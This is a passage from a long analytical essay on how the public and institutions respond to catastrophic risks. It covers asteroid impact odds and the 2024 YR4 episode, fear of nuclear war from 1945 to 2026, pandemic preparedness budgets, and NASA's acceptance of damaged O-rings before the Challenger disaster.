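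To estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth, astronomers first measure its position in a series of images. Many slightly different orbits fit those positions, because every measurement has some error. Computers project the possible orbits forward, and the impact probability is the share that hit Earth, weighted by how well each orbit fits the observations.

Size is harder to measure, since a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. The standard formula is

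diameter in km = 1,329 ÷ √(reflectivity) × 10^(−*H*/5),

where *H* is the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance (a higher number means fainter) and reflectivity is the fraction of sunlight it reflects. An asteroid with *H* = 24 is about 42 m across if it reflects 25% of the light and about 94 m if it reflects 5%. At the same density and speed, the larger one would have 11 times the energy.

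Finding an asteroid usually lowers the estimated risk, even though its path stays the same. Until astronomers find it, they have to assume it is as likely to hit Earth as the average member of its population. Once they know its orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. The European Space Agency (ESA) *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports 40,792 known near-Earth asteroids, but only 1,905 objects on ESA's list of possible impactors.

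The remaining risk comes mostly from asteroids nobody has found. If 50 of 924 kilometre-size asteroids are still undiscovered, and they are no more dangerous than the others, about 5% of the original risk remains. Five per cent of 2,800 expected deaths is 140, close to the roughly 100 that Boslough suggests. Under the asteroid test, man-made extinction risks are acceptable if they are smaller than the asteroid risk, so the limit falls as the search proceeds. For asteroids of at least 140 m, more than half the original risk remains, or about 1 in 20,000 a year on Nugent and colleagues' estimate.

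### The Torino scale and the 1% rule

The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 based on its size and its probability of hitting Earth. Level 0 means no likely consequences, and level 1 covers routine discoveries that need more observation. Levels 2 to 4 merit astronomers' attention, levels 5 to 7 indicate a threatening encounter, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions. An asteroid reaches level 3 if it has at least a 1% chance of hitting and could cause local destruction. It then also merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

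A one per cent chance of impact is also the point at which governments must be told, regardless of how frightened anyone is. NASA's rules then require it to notify other US agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a warning if the object is larger than 10 m. A second group, made up of space agencies, can start planning possible missions if the object is also larger than 50 m and the impact is less than 50 years away.

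Almost every warning of a 1% chance of impact should end in a miss. Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, estimated that asteroids about 60 m across hit Earth once every 5,000 years on average. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), he pointed out that if one warning in 100 comes true, there should be about 100 warnings for each impact, or one every 50 years. Warnings about smaller, more common objects would come more often.

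### The asteroid 2024 YR4

In January 2025 the warning network used the 1% rule for the first time outside an exercise. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reconstructed the case from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of the month it was at level 1 on the Torino scale. Asteroids reach that level two or three times a year, and most drop back to zero within days.

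This one's estimated chance of impact rose from about 0.5% on 21 January to more than 1% on 27 January, when NASA, ESA and a third group in Italy agreed to raise the asteroid to level 3. The three groups used separate methods and checked each other's data. On 29 January the warning network notified the United Nations, which told its member states the next day.

The mission planners met on 5 February and decided that it was too early to recommend a spacecraft. The asteroid would stay visible until April or May, and more observations, which cost little, would probably rule out an impact. If they did not, astronomers would learn little more until the asteroid returned in 2028, only four years before the possible impact. The planners therefore agreed to wait until it faded from view before deciding.

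NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while ESA's was 2.8% and the Italian group's 2.3%. Two days later NASA's estimate was well below 1%, and by 24 February it was 0.004%.

The asteroid still had a 3.8% chance of hitting the Moon after the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in March 2025, and a 4.3% chance after Webb observed it again in May. It then became too faint to follow, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit. But one team found two brief opportunities for Webb to see it in February 2026. NASA's *Planetary Defense* (2026) reported in March that the new observations had ruled out a lunar impact. The asteroid will pass more than 20,000 km from the Moon, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

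Asteroid 2024 YR4 was too small to threaten humanity as a whole. Webb measured its diameter as 60 m, give or take 7 m, so it has about 1/16,000 the volume of the 1.5 km asteroid in Chapman and Morrison's assessment. The closest comparison is the object that exploded over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908. An impact like that could destroy a city, but most of Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated land, and with years of warning people could leave. A 3% chance of losing an evacuated city is serious, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

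### Why the odds rose before they fell

The figure rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid could be, although it looked as if the asteroid was heading ever more directly for Earth. The possible positions on the day of the encounter formed a long, thin strip, with Earth somewhere along it. Each new observation shortened the strip, and as long as Earth was still inside, it took up a larger share.

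Suppose the strip is 2 million km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Earth is about 13,000 km across, so the chance of a hit is 0.65%. If new observations cut the strip to 1 million km and Earth is still inside, the chance doubles to 1.3%. At 420,000 km it is 3.1%. If the strip then shrinks to 300,000 km and no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to zero. In reality the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the strip than near the ends, but the effect is the same.

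The estimates were not wrong before they fell. A good estimate allows for what later observations may show, so if it will probably rise a little, it must also have some chance of falling a lot. In early February Farnocchia simulated how the impact probability might change with more data, and found that it would most likely drop below 0.1% but would exceed 20% in the worst case. For an asteroid that was going to hit, the probability would have shown the same early rise and then kept rising.

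### The press, the public and false alarms

Journalists published more than 100 reports about the asteroid, and NASA's updates on X each drew hundreds of thousands of views. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might fall, because the estimates were still uncertain. An amateur published one anyway. A newspaper redrew it with several extra countries under the asteroid's possible path, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

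Borzych judged the communication generally successful and found most of the coverage factual. However, his review was internal and examined news articles, not what readers believed or did.

Surveys before the scare found that many people approved of watching for asteroids, which ranked first among NASA's tasks in a Pew survey. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes strong, long-standing support for planetary defence in both American parties.

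If 99 warnings in 100 end in a miss, people may stop listening. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

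Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

The casualty figures deserve more weight than the surveys on whether false alarms endanger lives, because they record what happened rather than what people said they did. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Both surveys also found that people's beliefs about the local false-alarm rate did not match the actual rate. If false alarms do make people less responsive, they probably do so through experience rather than because people keep count. In the laboratory, a run of safe choices similarly weakened the effect of a later warning.

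Households have to respond to tornado warnings within minutes, often several times a year. The last asteroid scare on the scale of 2024 YR4 was in 2004, when the estimated chance that the 335 m asteroid Apophis would hit Earth reached 2.7%. Neither scare required the public to do anything. Public fatigue therefore matters less for asteroids, at least until an impact is likely enough to require an evacuation. Fatigue among specialists could matter sooner. NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing telescopes, and Borzych describes how hard it is to alert observers early without sending them too many false alarms.

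### Is it reasonable to ignore asteroids?

Most people can reasonably leave asteroid risk to specialists, because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids that could cause a global disaster. Delegation also seemed to work properly in the case of asteroid 2024 YR4. Specialists noticed a remote threat, told governments when the risk crossed a threshold set in advance, and stood down when the evidence changed.

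The system was less robust than the outcome suggests. The radar telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, could probably have ruled out the impact early, but it collapsed in 2020. The remaining radar, in California, could observe the asteroid only until about 29 December, and NASA had not yet confirmed by then that the asteroid was at level 1. Wildfires then closed the NASA laboratory that calculates impact probabilities, and the work depended largely on Farnocchia, who was at home in Idaho.

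Detection is also well ahead of defence. DART changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, but no spacecraft is ready to do it again. NASA engineers calculated that a mission to inspect 2024 YR4 could in theory launch in December 2025, but concluded that nobody could prepare one that quickly. Comets are another gap, because they can arrive from the outer solar system with very little warning.

The programme's future is not secure either. In *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), NASA's inspector general warned that a lack of staffing, structure and resources could keep the agency from meeting its long-term goals, and recommended a long-range plan. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projected that planetary defence spending would fall from $346 million in 2027 to about $80 million a year once spending on the NEO Surveyor telescope had peaked.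 Some decline is natural when a telescope is finished, but $80 million a year would leave little for a spacecraft that could deflect an asteroid the telescope finds.

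## Nuclear war: fear that faded while the weapons remained

Governments created the danger of nuclear war, unlike the danger from asteroids, and citizens rely on the same governments that own the weapons to prevent such a war. In 2025, nine countries had about 12,300 warheads, and the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain held more than 11,800 of them, according to *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

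The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen by more than 80%. Public fear has not tracked this number. It fell during the 1950s, when the arsenals were growing, and rose after 2022, when they were much smaller. People may be responding to how likely a war seems, while the number of warheads mainly determines how much harm a war could do, so the mismatch is not irrational in itself.

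### Public concern from 1945 to 2026

Two months after the Second World War, 53% of Americans polled by Gallup thought the country could develop a way to protect itself from the atomic bomb, and 22% thought it could not (Lyons, *The Gallup Brain*).

Gallup later asked Americans repeatedly whether they expected another world war within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects the answers. In March 1951, during the Korean War, 76% expected one. By August 1959, only 19% did. The figure rose to 53% in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and fell to 24% by April 1963. Gallup changed the wording slightly over the years, and the question asked about a world war, not a nuclear one. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that from 1946 onwards, between 63% and 79% of Americans believed any major war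 would be nuclear.

Fear of war probably peaked in the last week of October 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. No national poll covers that week, so the peak is an assumption, but the decline afterwards is well documented. Six months after the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War, Americans were less afraid of war than at almost any time in the previous decade.

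Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* dates the long decline in American concern about nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980. Concern returned in the early 1980s, when 77% of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if both superpowers took part. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, and that only 29% did by 1989.

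Evidence for the years after the Cold War is thinner and less consistent. Kause and colleagues write that the perceived risk stayed lower for decades, but they cite the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock reflects experts' judgement rather than the public's. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke surveyed 1,301 Americans for *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (1994) and found that a majority thought the post-Cold War situation had made nuclear war more likely. Interest may have faded more than fear did. In *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), the FrameWorks Institute tried to work out how campaigners could get the public to care about the subject again.

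Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought nuclear war back into the news. In an annual survey described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the share of Americans concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on their country rose from 60% to 71% in a year. The increase was modest, partly because so many had already said they were concerned. By mid-2022, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

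New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* points out that the two largest arsenals had no limits for the first time in 50 years. That month Polskie Radio (2026) reported a Politico poll in which the share of Western voters expecting a world war within five years had risen sharply since March 2025. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the share rose from 38% to 46% in the United States and from 30% to 43% in Britain, but fell slightly in Germany, to 23%. The treaty's expiry probably explains little of this rise, since the comparison covers almost a year of other alarming news.

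### Open and direct questions

Pollsters can ask people directly how likely or how frightening a nuclear war is, or they can ask an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, examined why the two methods gave such different impressions of American opinion. Many people said a nuclear war was likely, but few named it as one of the country's most important problems, except for a few years in the mid-1980s.

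A direct question about nuclear war brings the subject to mind, and people can easily agree that it is worrying. An open question requires them to weigh it against prices, crime and everything else they might mention. Gallup's version also asked about the problem facing the country "today", so a person might have left out a war they expected in ten years.

A survey from the Cuban missile crisis shows how far the answers can differ even among the same people. The National Opinion Research Center had interviewed residents of four small Illinois communities in the spring of 1962. It went back to two of them between 27 October and 4 November and interviewed 547 people again. Smith reports their answers to several questions:

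| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had they thought about the world situation in the past week? | 93% had |
| Had they thought about the atomic bomb or fallout? | 65% had |
| What had bothered them most in the past week? | 41% mentioned Cuba |
| What worried them most, with no period stated? | 23% mentioned Cuba |
| What had most affected their family in the past six months? | 7% mentioned national or international politics |

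A newspaper could have used these interviews to report either that almost everyone was preoccupied with the crisis or that hardly anyone was. Interviewees who mentioned Cuba mostly meant the situation in general. Only 2% of all the worries people listed for that week concerned surviving a war.

Recent polls mostly use direct questions, so they tend to show a worried public. In YouGov's late-2025 survey, *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US...*, 65% of Americans were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war, close to the 69% in March 2022. But 52% had never considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. Semafor reported a 2026 Gallup poll in which respondents could rate any number of foreign policy goals "very important", and eight in ten Americans gave that rating to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

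Questions about voting are a harder test of concern, because voters have to weigh one issue against others. In NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* (2026), a poll commissioned by groups that favour arms control, 91% of registered voters wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits. Yet 41% said a candidate's support for such limits would make no difference to their vote. In another poll, reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 40% of voters trusted the Republicans more on nuclear weapons and 40% the Democrats, and 84% of each party's supporters chose their own party. Politicians who neglect the issue therefore have little reason to expect voters to punish them.

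### What people did when war seemed close

The Illinois interviews suggest a calmer October 1962 than popular accounts, which describe something close to panic. A Harvard professor recalled that his students were "literally scared for their lives". Only 11.5% of the Illinois residents had done anything differently because of the missile crisis, and 4%, or about 22 people, had done anything for their own safety. Residents drank more but reported little change in symptoms of stress, and a smaller share had thought about death than in the spring.

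But these were small communities, and some of the interviews took place after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw the missiles. Residents of a small Illinois town also had less reason to flee than residents of New York, and they may have sensibly concluded that there was nothing useful to do. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) describes a study that found births increased in states closer to Cuba nine months after the crisis. In Florida the increase was less than 0.2 children per thousand women, which is too small to change the conclusion much.

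In November 1983, American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Fiske reviewed the many studies of its effects and found that people thought about nuclear war more often, whether or not they had watched the film, and that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving one. Some called an antinuclear group's telephone number, mainly to ask for information. But the White House and Congress did not receive large numbers of letters, and many studies found no effect on opinions about arms control or defence spending.

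The extra attention faded within several weeks. By comparison, extra insurance purchases after a flood took nine years to disappear. The film's viewers had not lost anything, and they had nothing as simple to buy as an insurance policy.

### How investors reacted to the Cuban crisis

Investors had money at stake in October 1962, so share prices might reveal more than interviews. *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021) studied the first day of trading after President Kennedy announced on television that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. American shares fell by 2.63%. Burdekin and Siklos note that the market had larger one-day falls earlier that year.

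The fall was small, but investors were apparently thinking about which companies a war would destroy. Finer compared companies headquartered in the ten largest urban areas, the most likely targets, with companies based elsewhere. After adjusting for industry and other influences on returns, he found that shares in the big-city companies fell by an extra 0.73 percentage points. Among larger companies the difference was 0.99 points, and it shrank as the crisis eased. When he assigned companies to locations at random, he rarely got a difference as large.

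It is harder to say whether investors took the danger seriously enough. If they expected a nuclear war to wipe out half the value of American companies, a 2.63% fall in share prices means, ignoring their dislike of risk, that they thought war had become about 5 percentage points more likely (2.63 ÷ 0.5). If they expected to lose 90%, it means about 3 points.

Finer made a fuller calculation using opinion polls and a list of earlier crises. The public's answers implied a 9% chance that a crisis of this kind would end in nuclear war. To reconcile that figure with the small fall in prices, he had to assume that investors minded risk much less than economists usually find. He concluded that investors may have underreacted, that they may have been less averse to risk than usual, or that the polls may poorly reflect what investors believed.

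Share prices are also a flawed measure of this danger, because an investor who sells everything just before an annihilating war will not live to spend the money. Prices can reflect only the risk of wars that leave owners, companies and courts behind. In 1963 most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, which may be why prices moved at all. Econlib (2017) therefore warns against taking comfort from a small market reaction to a risk of apocalypse.

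### Saving less for a future that may not come

Fear of nuclear war might also show in how much people save. If the chance of a war that would make savings worthless is 1% a year, money put aside for 30 years has a 74% chance of being useful. Anyone who believes this has a reason to spend more now. The economist Joel Slemrod tested the idea in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving in the United States after 1945.

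Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, then compared 19 rich countries using surveys from 1981 to 1984. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after adjusting for other influences on saving.

That is an enormous effect, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The estimate rests on only 19 countries, which differ in pensions, taxes, the age of their population and much else that affects saving. Adjusting for several of these differences at once leaves little information for estimating the effect of fear. The estimate also fits the American record badly. If it applied over time, the drop in pessimism from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989 should have raised the saving rate by about 9 points, but American households saved a smaller share of their income at the end of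 the decade than at the start. This comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions.

Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. Using telephone surveys from April and October 1990, Russett and Slemrod found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. This makes it more plausible that fear of nuclear war reduces saving, but people who are pessimistic in general may both expect war and see little point in saving, and psychological questions can't fully rule that out. Someone who expects to survive a war might instead save more to prepare for it.

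The saving studies suggest that nuclear fear may have affected some private decisions without people mentioning it, but they don't establish how large the effect was. The more direct evidence from October 1962 shows little change in behaviour even when war seemed close.

### Why people did so little

Fiske's review found that most people expected a nuclear war to be horrific and did not expect to survive it, yet they seldom worried and did nothing about it. On average, people in one American city put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and people in another put it at one in two. She compared this with a cancer diagnosis with similar odds, which would greatly upset most patients.

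Helplessness may explain the inaction. According to Fiske, antinuclear activists thought about the subject for several minutes a day and believed that citizens could influence what governments did. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that nobody could prevent a war but that they could survive one. Unlike most people, both groups believed they could do something useful. This is a correlation, and joining a campaign may itself make people feel more effective. Most citizens also do little about any political issue beyond voting, so their inaction on nuclear weapons needs less explanation than it seems to.

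People who can do nothing about a danger may still worry about it, so helplessness doesn't explain why they seldom worried about nuclear war. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied the survivors of Hiroshima, called this lack of emotion psychic numbing. In his account, people lose the capacity to feel anything about a horror too great to take in, even though they know the facts. When asked in surveys to describe a nuclear war, Americans tended to talk in general terms about ruined buildings and barren land. Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human suffering.

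The difference fits Lifton's theory, but people who have never seen an atomic bombing would probably describe one vaguely even if nothing were suppressing their feelings. Viewers of *The Day After* readily became frightened and depressed. Numbing is also hard to test, because anyone who denies being afraid can be counted as numb. The flood and gambling studies support a simpler account, in which people rarely worry about something they have never experienced and seldom have reason to think about.

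People may also stay calm because they trust deterrence, believing that no government would start a war in which retaliation would destroy it. Polls only partly support this explanation. In 2025, 33% of Americans told YouGov that their country's nuclear weapons made them feel safer, 26% said less safe, and 33% said the weapons made no difference. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel safer (54% versus 23%). But 69% of Americans thought nuclear weapons made the world more dangerous, so trust in deterrence can't be what keeps most of them calm.

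Concern may instead have risen and fallen because the danger did. People expected war when the superpowers were in conflict over Korea and Berlin, and relaxed when relations improved. Scouras argues in *Framing the Questions* that war with Russia became both less likely and less destructive after the Cold War, and that people then tended to discount the remaining threat. Changes in the danger explain the timing of the swings better than the other accounts do. Flood insurance sales, by contrast, rise and fall even though the risk stays the same.

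Even so, the public's view of the danger did not always improve when relations did, as the 1994 survey shows. A real reduction in danger also can't explain why so few people acted in October 1962 or 1983, when they thought the danger was high. The most likely explanation is that news of conflict changed how probable people thought war was, but most of them saw nothing they could do about it and soon returned to matters they could influence.

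Leaving the matter to governments is also riskier than leaving asteroids to astronomers, because a government may deliberately raise the risk of war to make an opponent back down. According to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, the expert community working on preventing nuclear war has all but disappeared since the Cold War, although governments still treat nuclear security as a major issue. Most citizens leave the risk to others, but parts of it may well be neglected.

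### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No one has a reliable estimate of how likely nuclear war is. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting asteroids and calculating their orbits, but countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes even that case's relevance today as highly questionable.

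With so few wars to count, analysts can try to estimate the risk by multiplying the frequency of crises by the chance that each one ends in war. Finer derived a 9% chance from public opinion. At that figure, one serious crisis every ten years implies a risk of 0.9% a year, while one every fifty years implies 0.18%. The estimate changes fivefold depending on which confrontations count as serious, and the 9% only measures what the public believed.

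The most popular argument for a low estimate of the risk is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the annual chance of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of going 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The record is therefore good evidence against a steady risk of 5% a year and fairly good evidence against 3%. It doesn't rule out 1%, which would have produced the same record almost half the time. Yet even a 1% annual risk is alarming, because over an average lifetime of 71 years it amounts to about a 51% chance of at least one nuclear war.

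The record should still change people's minds a little. Suppose someone in 1945 thought a steady risk of 1% a year and a steady risk of 0.1% were equally likely. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is about 44% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower one, so she should now put the chance that the higher figure is right at about 32%. She has reason to be somewhat more optimistic, but not to forget about the danger. *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable* (2023) makes a similar point about deterrence, arguing that after 78 years nobody could say whether it was delicate or robust, although people often spoke as if they knew.

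The risk has surely varied over time. A few days in October 1962 may have been more dangerous than whole decades since. American planners thought there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were 43,000, and they did not know those troops had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. At sea, a Soviet submarine captain who believed he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Finer recounts that another officer noticed only by chance that the Americans were signalling an apology.

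In a simple count of nuclear wars, 1962 is just another year without one. Near misses provide more information, but people can interpret them in opposite ways. Someone who trusts the system will say that the officer stopped the launch as he was supposed to, while someone who doesn't will say that he was lucky. The count is also biased when a war might leave no survivors, because anyone able to do the counting will find that their own civilisation has never gone extinct, whether the risk was high or low. This bias matters less for limited nuclear wars, which would leave many survivors.

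Even a low estimate of the risk of nuclear war means a large expected loss. If the risk is 0.1% a year and a war would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. That is about a thousand times the recent estimate for asteroids, a danger that most people can reasonably leave to others.

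## Pandemic budgets and Shuttle seals: institutions that knew

A family can forget about floods because nobody in it has seen one. Governments and space agencies have less excuse for forgetting a risk, since they keep records, employ specialists and can plan over decades. Yet American preparations for pandemics and NASA's handling of the Space Shuttle both ended in deaths that specialists had warned about.

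### Warnings and money before COVID-19

The chance of a severe pandemic is substantial. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the annual chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people. Their estimate ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period. Over 71 years that comes to between 19% and 74%. Even 0.3% is more than thirty times the estimated annual chance that an asteroid at least 140 m across hits Earth.

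Governments had plenty of warning. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel the World Health Organization and the World Bank had created, said a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Earlier that year American officials had rehearsed their response to an imaginary influenza from China that killed 586,000 Americans.

Money for preparedness came mostly after a scare. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave states and cities $940 million for health emergencies in 2002. By 2020 the same grant was $675 million, about half its original value after inflation. When bird flu spread in 2005, President Bush asked for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided most of it. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa brought another $5.4 billion in 2014. Emergency money can buy vaccines and masks, but a health department can't easily use it to employ laboratory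 staff for twenty years.

The specialists remained concerned. Kunreuther and Slovic, in *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change*, report that by mid-February 2020 epidemiologists were urgently warning national leaders that the new coronavirus would probably kill many people around the world. American leaders did not obtain enough test kits or find out who was infected. Kunreuther and Slovic attribute much of the delay to errors of judgement, above all a failure to grasp exponential growth. Confirmed cases in the United States rose from 70 on 29 February to 188,049 at the end of March, doubling about every 2.7 days, although wider testing explains part of the rise.

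In one experiment, people saw a pollution index rise from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years and had to guess its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 21,000, but many guessed less than a tenth of that.

South Koreans presumably find exponential growth as hard to picture as Americans do, but by mid-March 2020 their country had carried out 5,200 tests per million people, against 74 in the United States. South Korea had changed its procedures after a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, while few Americans had been seriously ill in recent epidemics. Bad intuition may explain why people were slow to worry, but the difference in testing depended on what each government had prepared.

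### Forgetting, and deciding to cut

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, which should have led the government to spend heavily on pandemic preparedness. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on vaccines, tests and monitoring over seven to ten years, but Congress never provided most of the money.

The cuts that followed in 2025 were different. In March the US health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health agencies, saying the pandemic was over. A court blocked the cancellation in states that sued. In August the department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, because the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said such vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to end a $240 million programme that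 prepares hospitals for emergencies, arguing that states could do more of the work.

Forgetting explains the slow decline in preparedness funding before 2020 fairly well. The state grants lost half their value without anyone having to argue against preparedness. Forgetting explains the 2025 decisions poorly, because officials gave public reasons for them and fought over them in court. Those decisions also singled out a vaccine technology that the new administration distrusted. People who think the decisions were reckless disagree with a political choice, which more reminders about the 1918 pandemic would probably not have changed. Fading concern may still have made the cuts easier, since voters who had stopped thinking about pandemics were less likely to punish anyone for cutting the funding.

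International cooperation has also been slow. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the first COVID-19 cases. They left the hardest question, how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex still to be negotiated. The agreement needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and countries could not sign it until they had adopted the annex. The United States had withdrawn from the talks, and it left WHO in January 2026.

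### How burnt seals became acceptable

NASA, by contrast, closely monitored the part whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped launch the Shuttle. Each joint between segments had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second as a backup to the first. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

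The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the failure back nine years. Engineers repeatedly found the seals in worse condition than the design allowed, but managers continued to justify flying.

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure the joint opened, when it should have closed | Thiokol saw no significant problem |
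| November 1981 | Gas had burned 1.3 mm into a main seal | Nobody reported it at NASA's final review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had burned main seals in two joints on one flight | NASA accepted the possibility of more burns |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past main seals on the coldest flight so far | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main seal had burned 4.3 mm and never sealed, and its backup was damaged | NASA formally barred further launches, then waived the bar each time |

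Some engineers had objected from the start. Leon Ray of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch sent two more memos up the hierarchy, and the commission found no reply to either.

In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup seal might not work once pressure had bent the joint open. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials waived this requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Many of them still believed that the backup seal would work in all but extreme cases.

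After the damage of February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn at most 2.29 mm into a seal. In a laboratory test, a seal with 2.41 mm missing still held. Managers used this margin of about 5% to justify later flights, accepting a limited amount of damage that the designers had never expected.

A leak test meant to make the joints safer made burns more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two seals. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas shot through them onto the rubber. Inspectors had found damage in only one joint between segments in the first nine flights, but after the change they found it on more than half of all missions. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection, but kept the higher pressure because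 testing at that pressure showed that the main seal could work.

The burn in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy that this cast doubt on the calculation for every other joint too. Mulloy replied that the seal had been faulty from the start and that a low-pressure leak check had missed the fault. He had imposed the restriction on launches himself, and he waived it for six flights in a row.

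There is no record of a waiver for *Challenger*. Thiokol had asked NASA in December 1985 to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked one of them, Brian Russell, why he had recommended closing it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry a mistake.

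### The coldest launch

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the January 1985 flight. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The engineers had a stronger case than they managed to present. That night the participants compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, and saw no pattern because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

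If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300.

This was a good reason to wait for a warmer day, and NASA already had the data in its files. We can't tell from those data how likely a disaster was at 36°F, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

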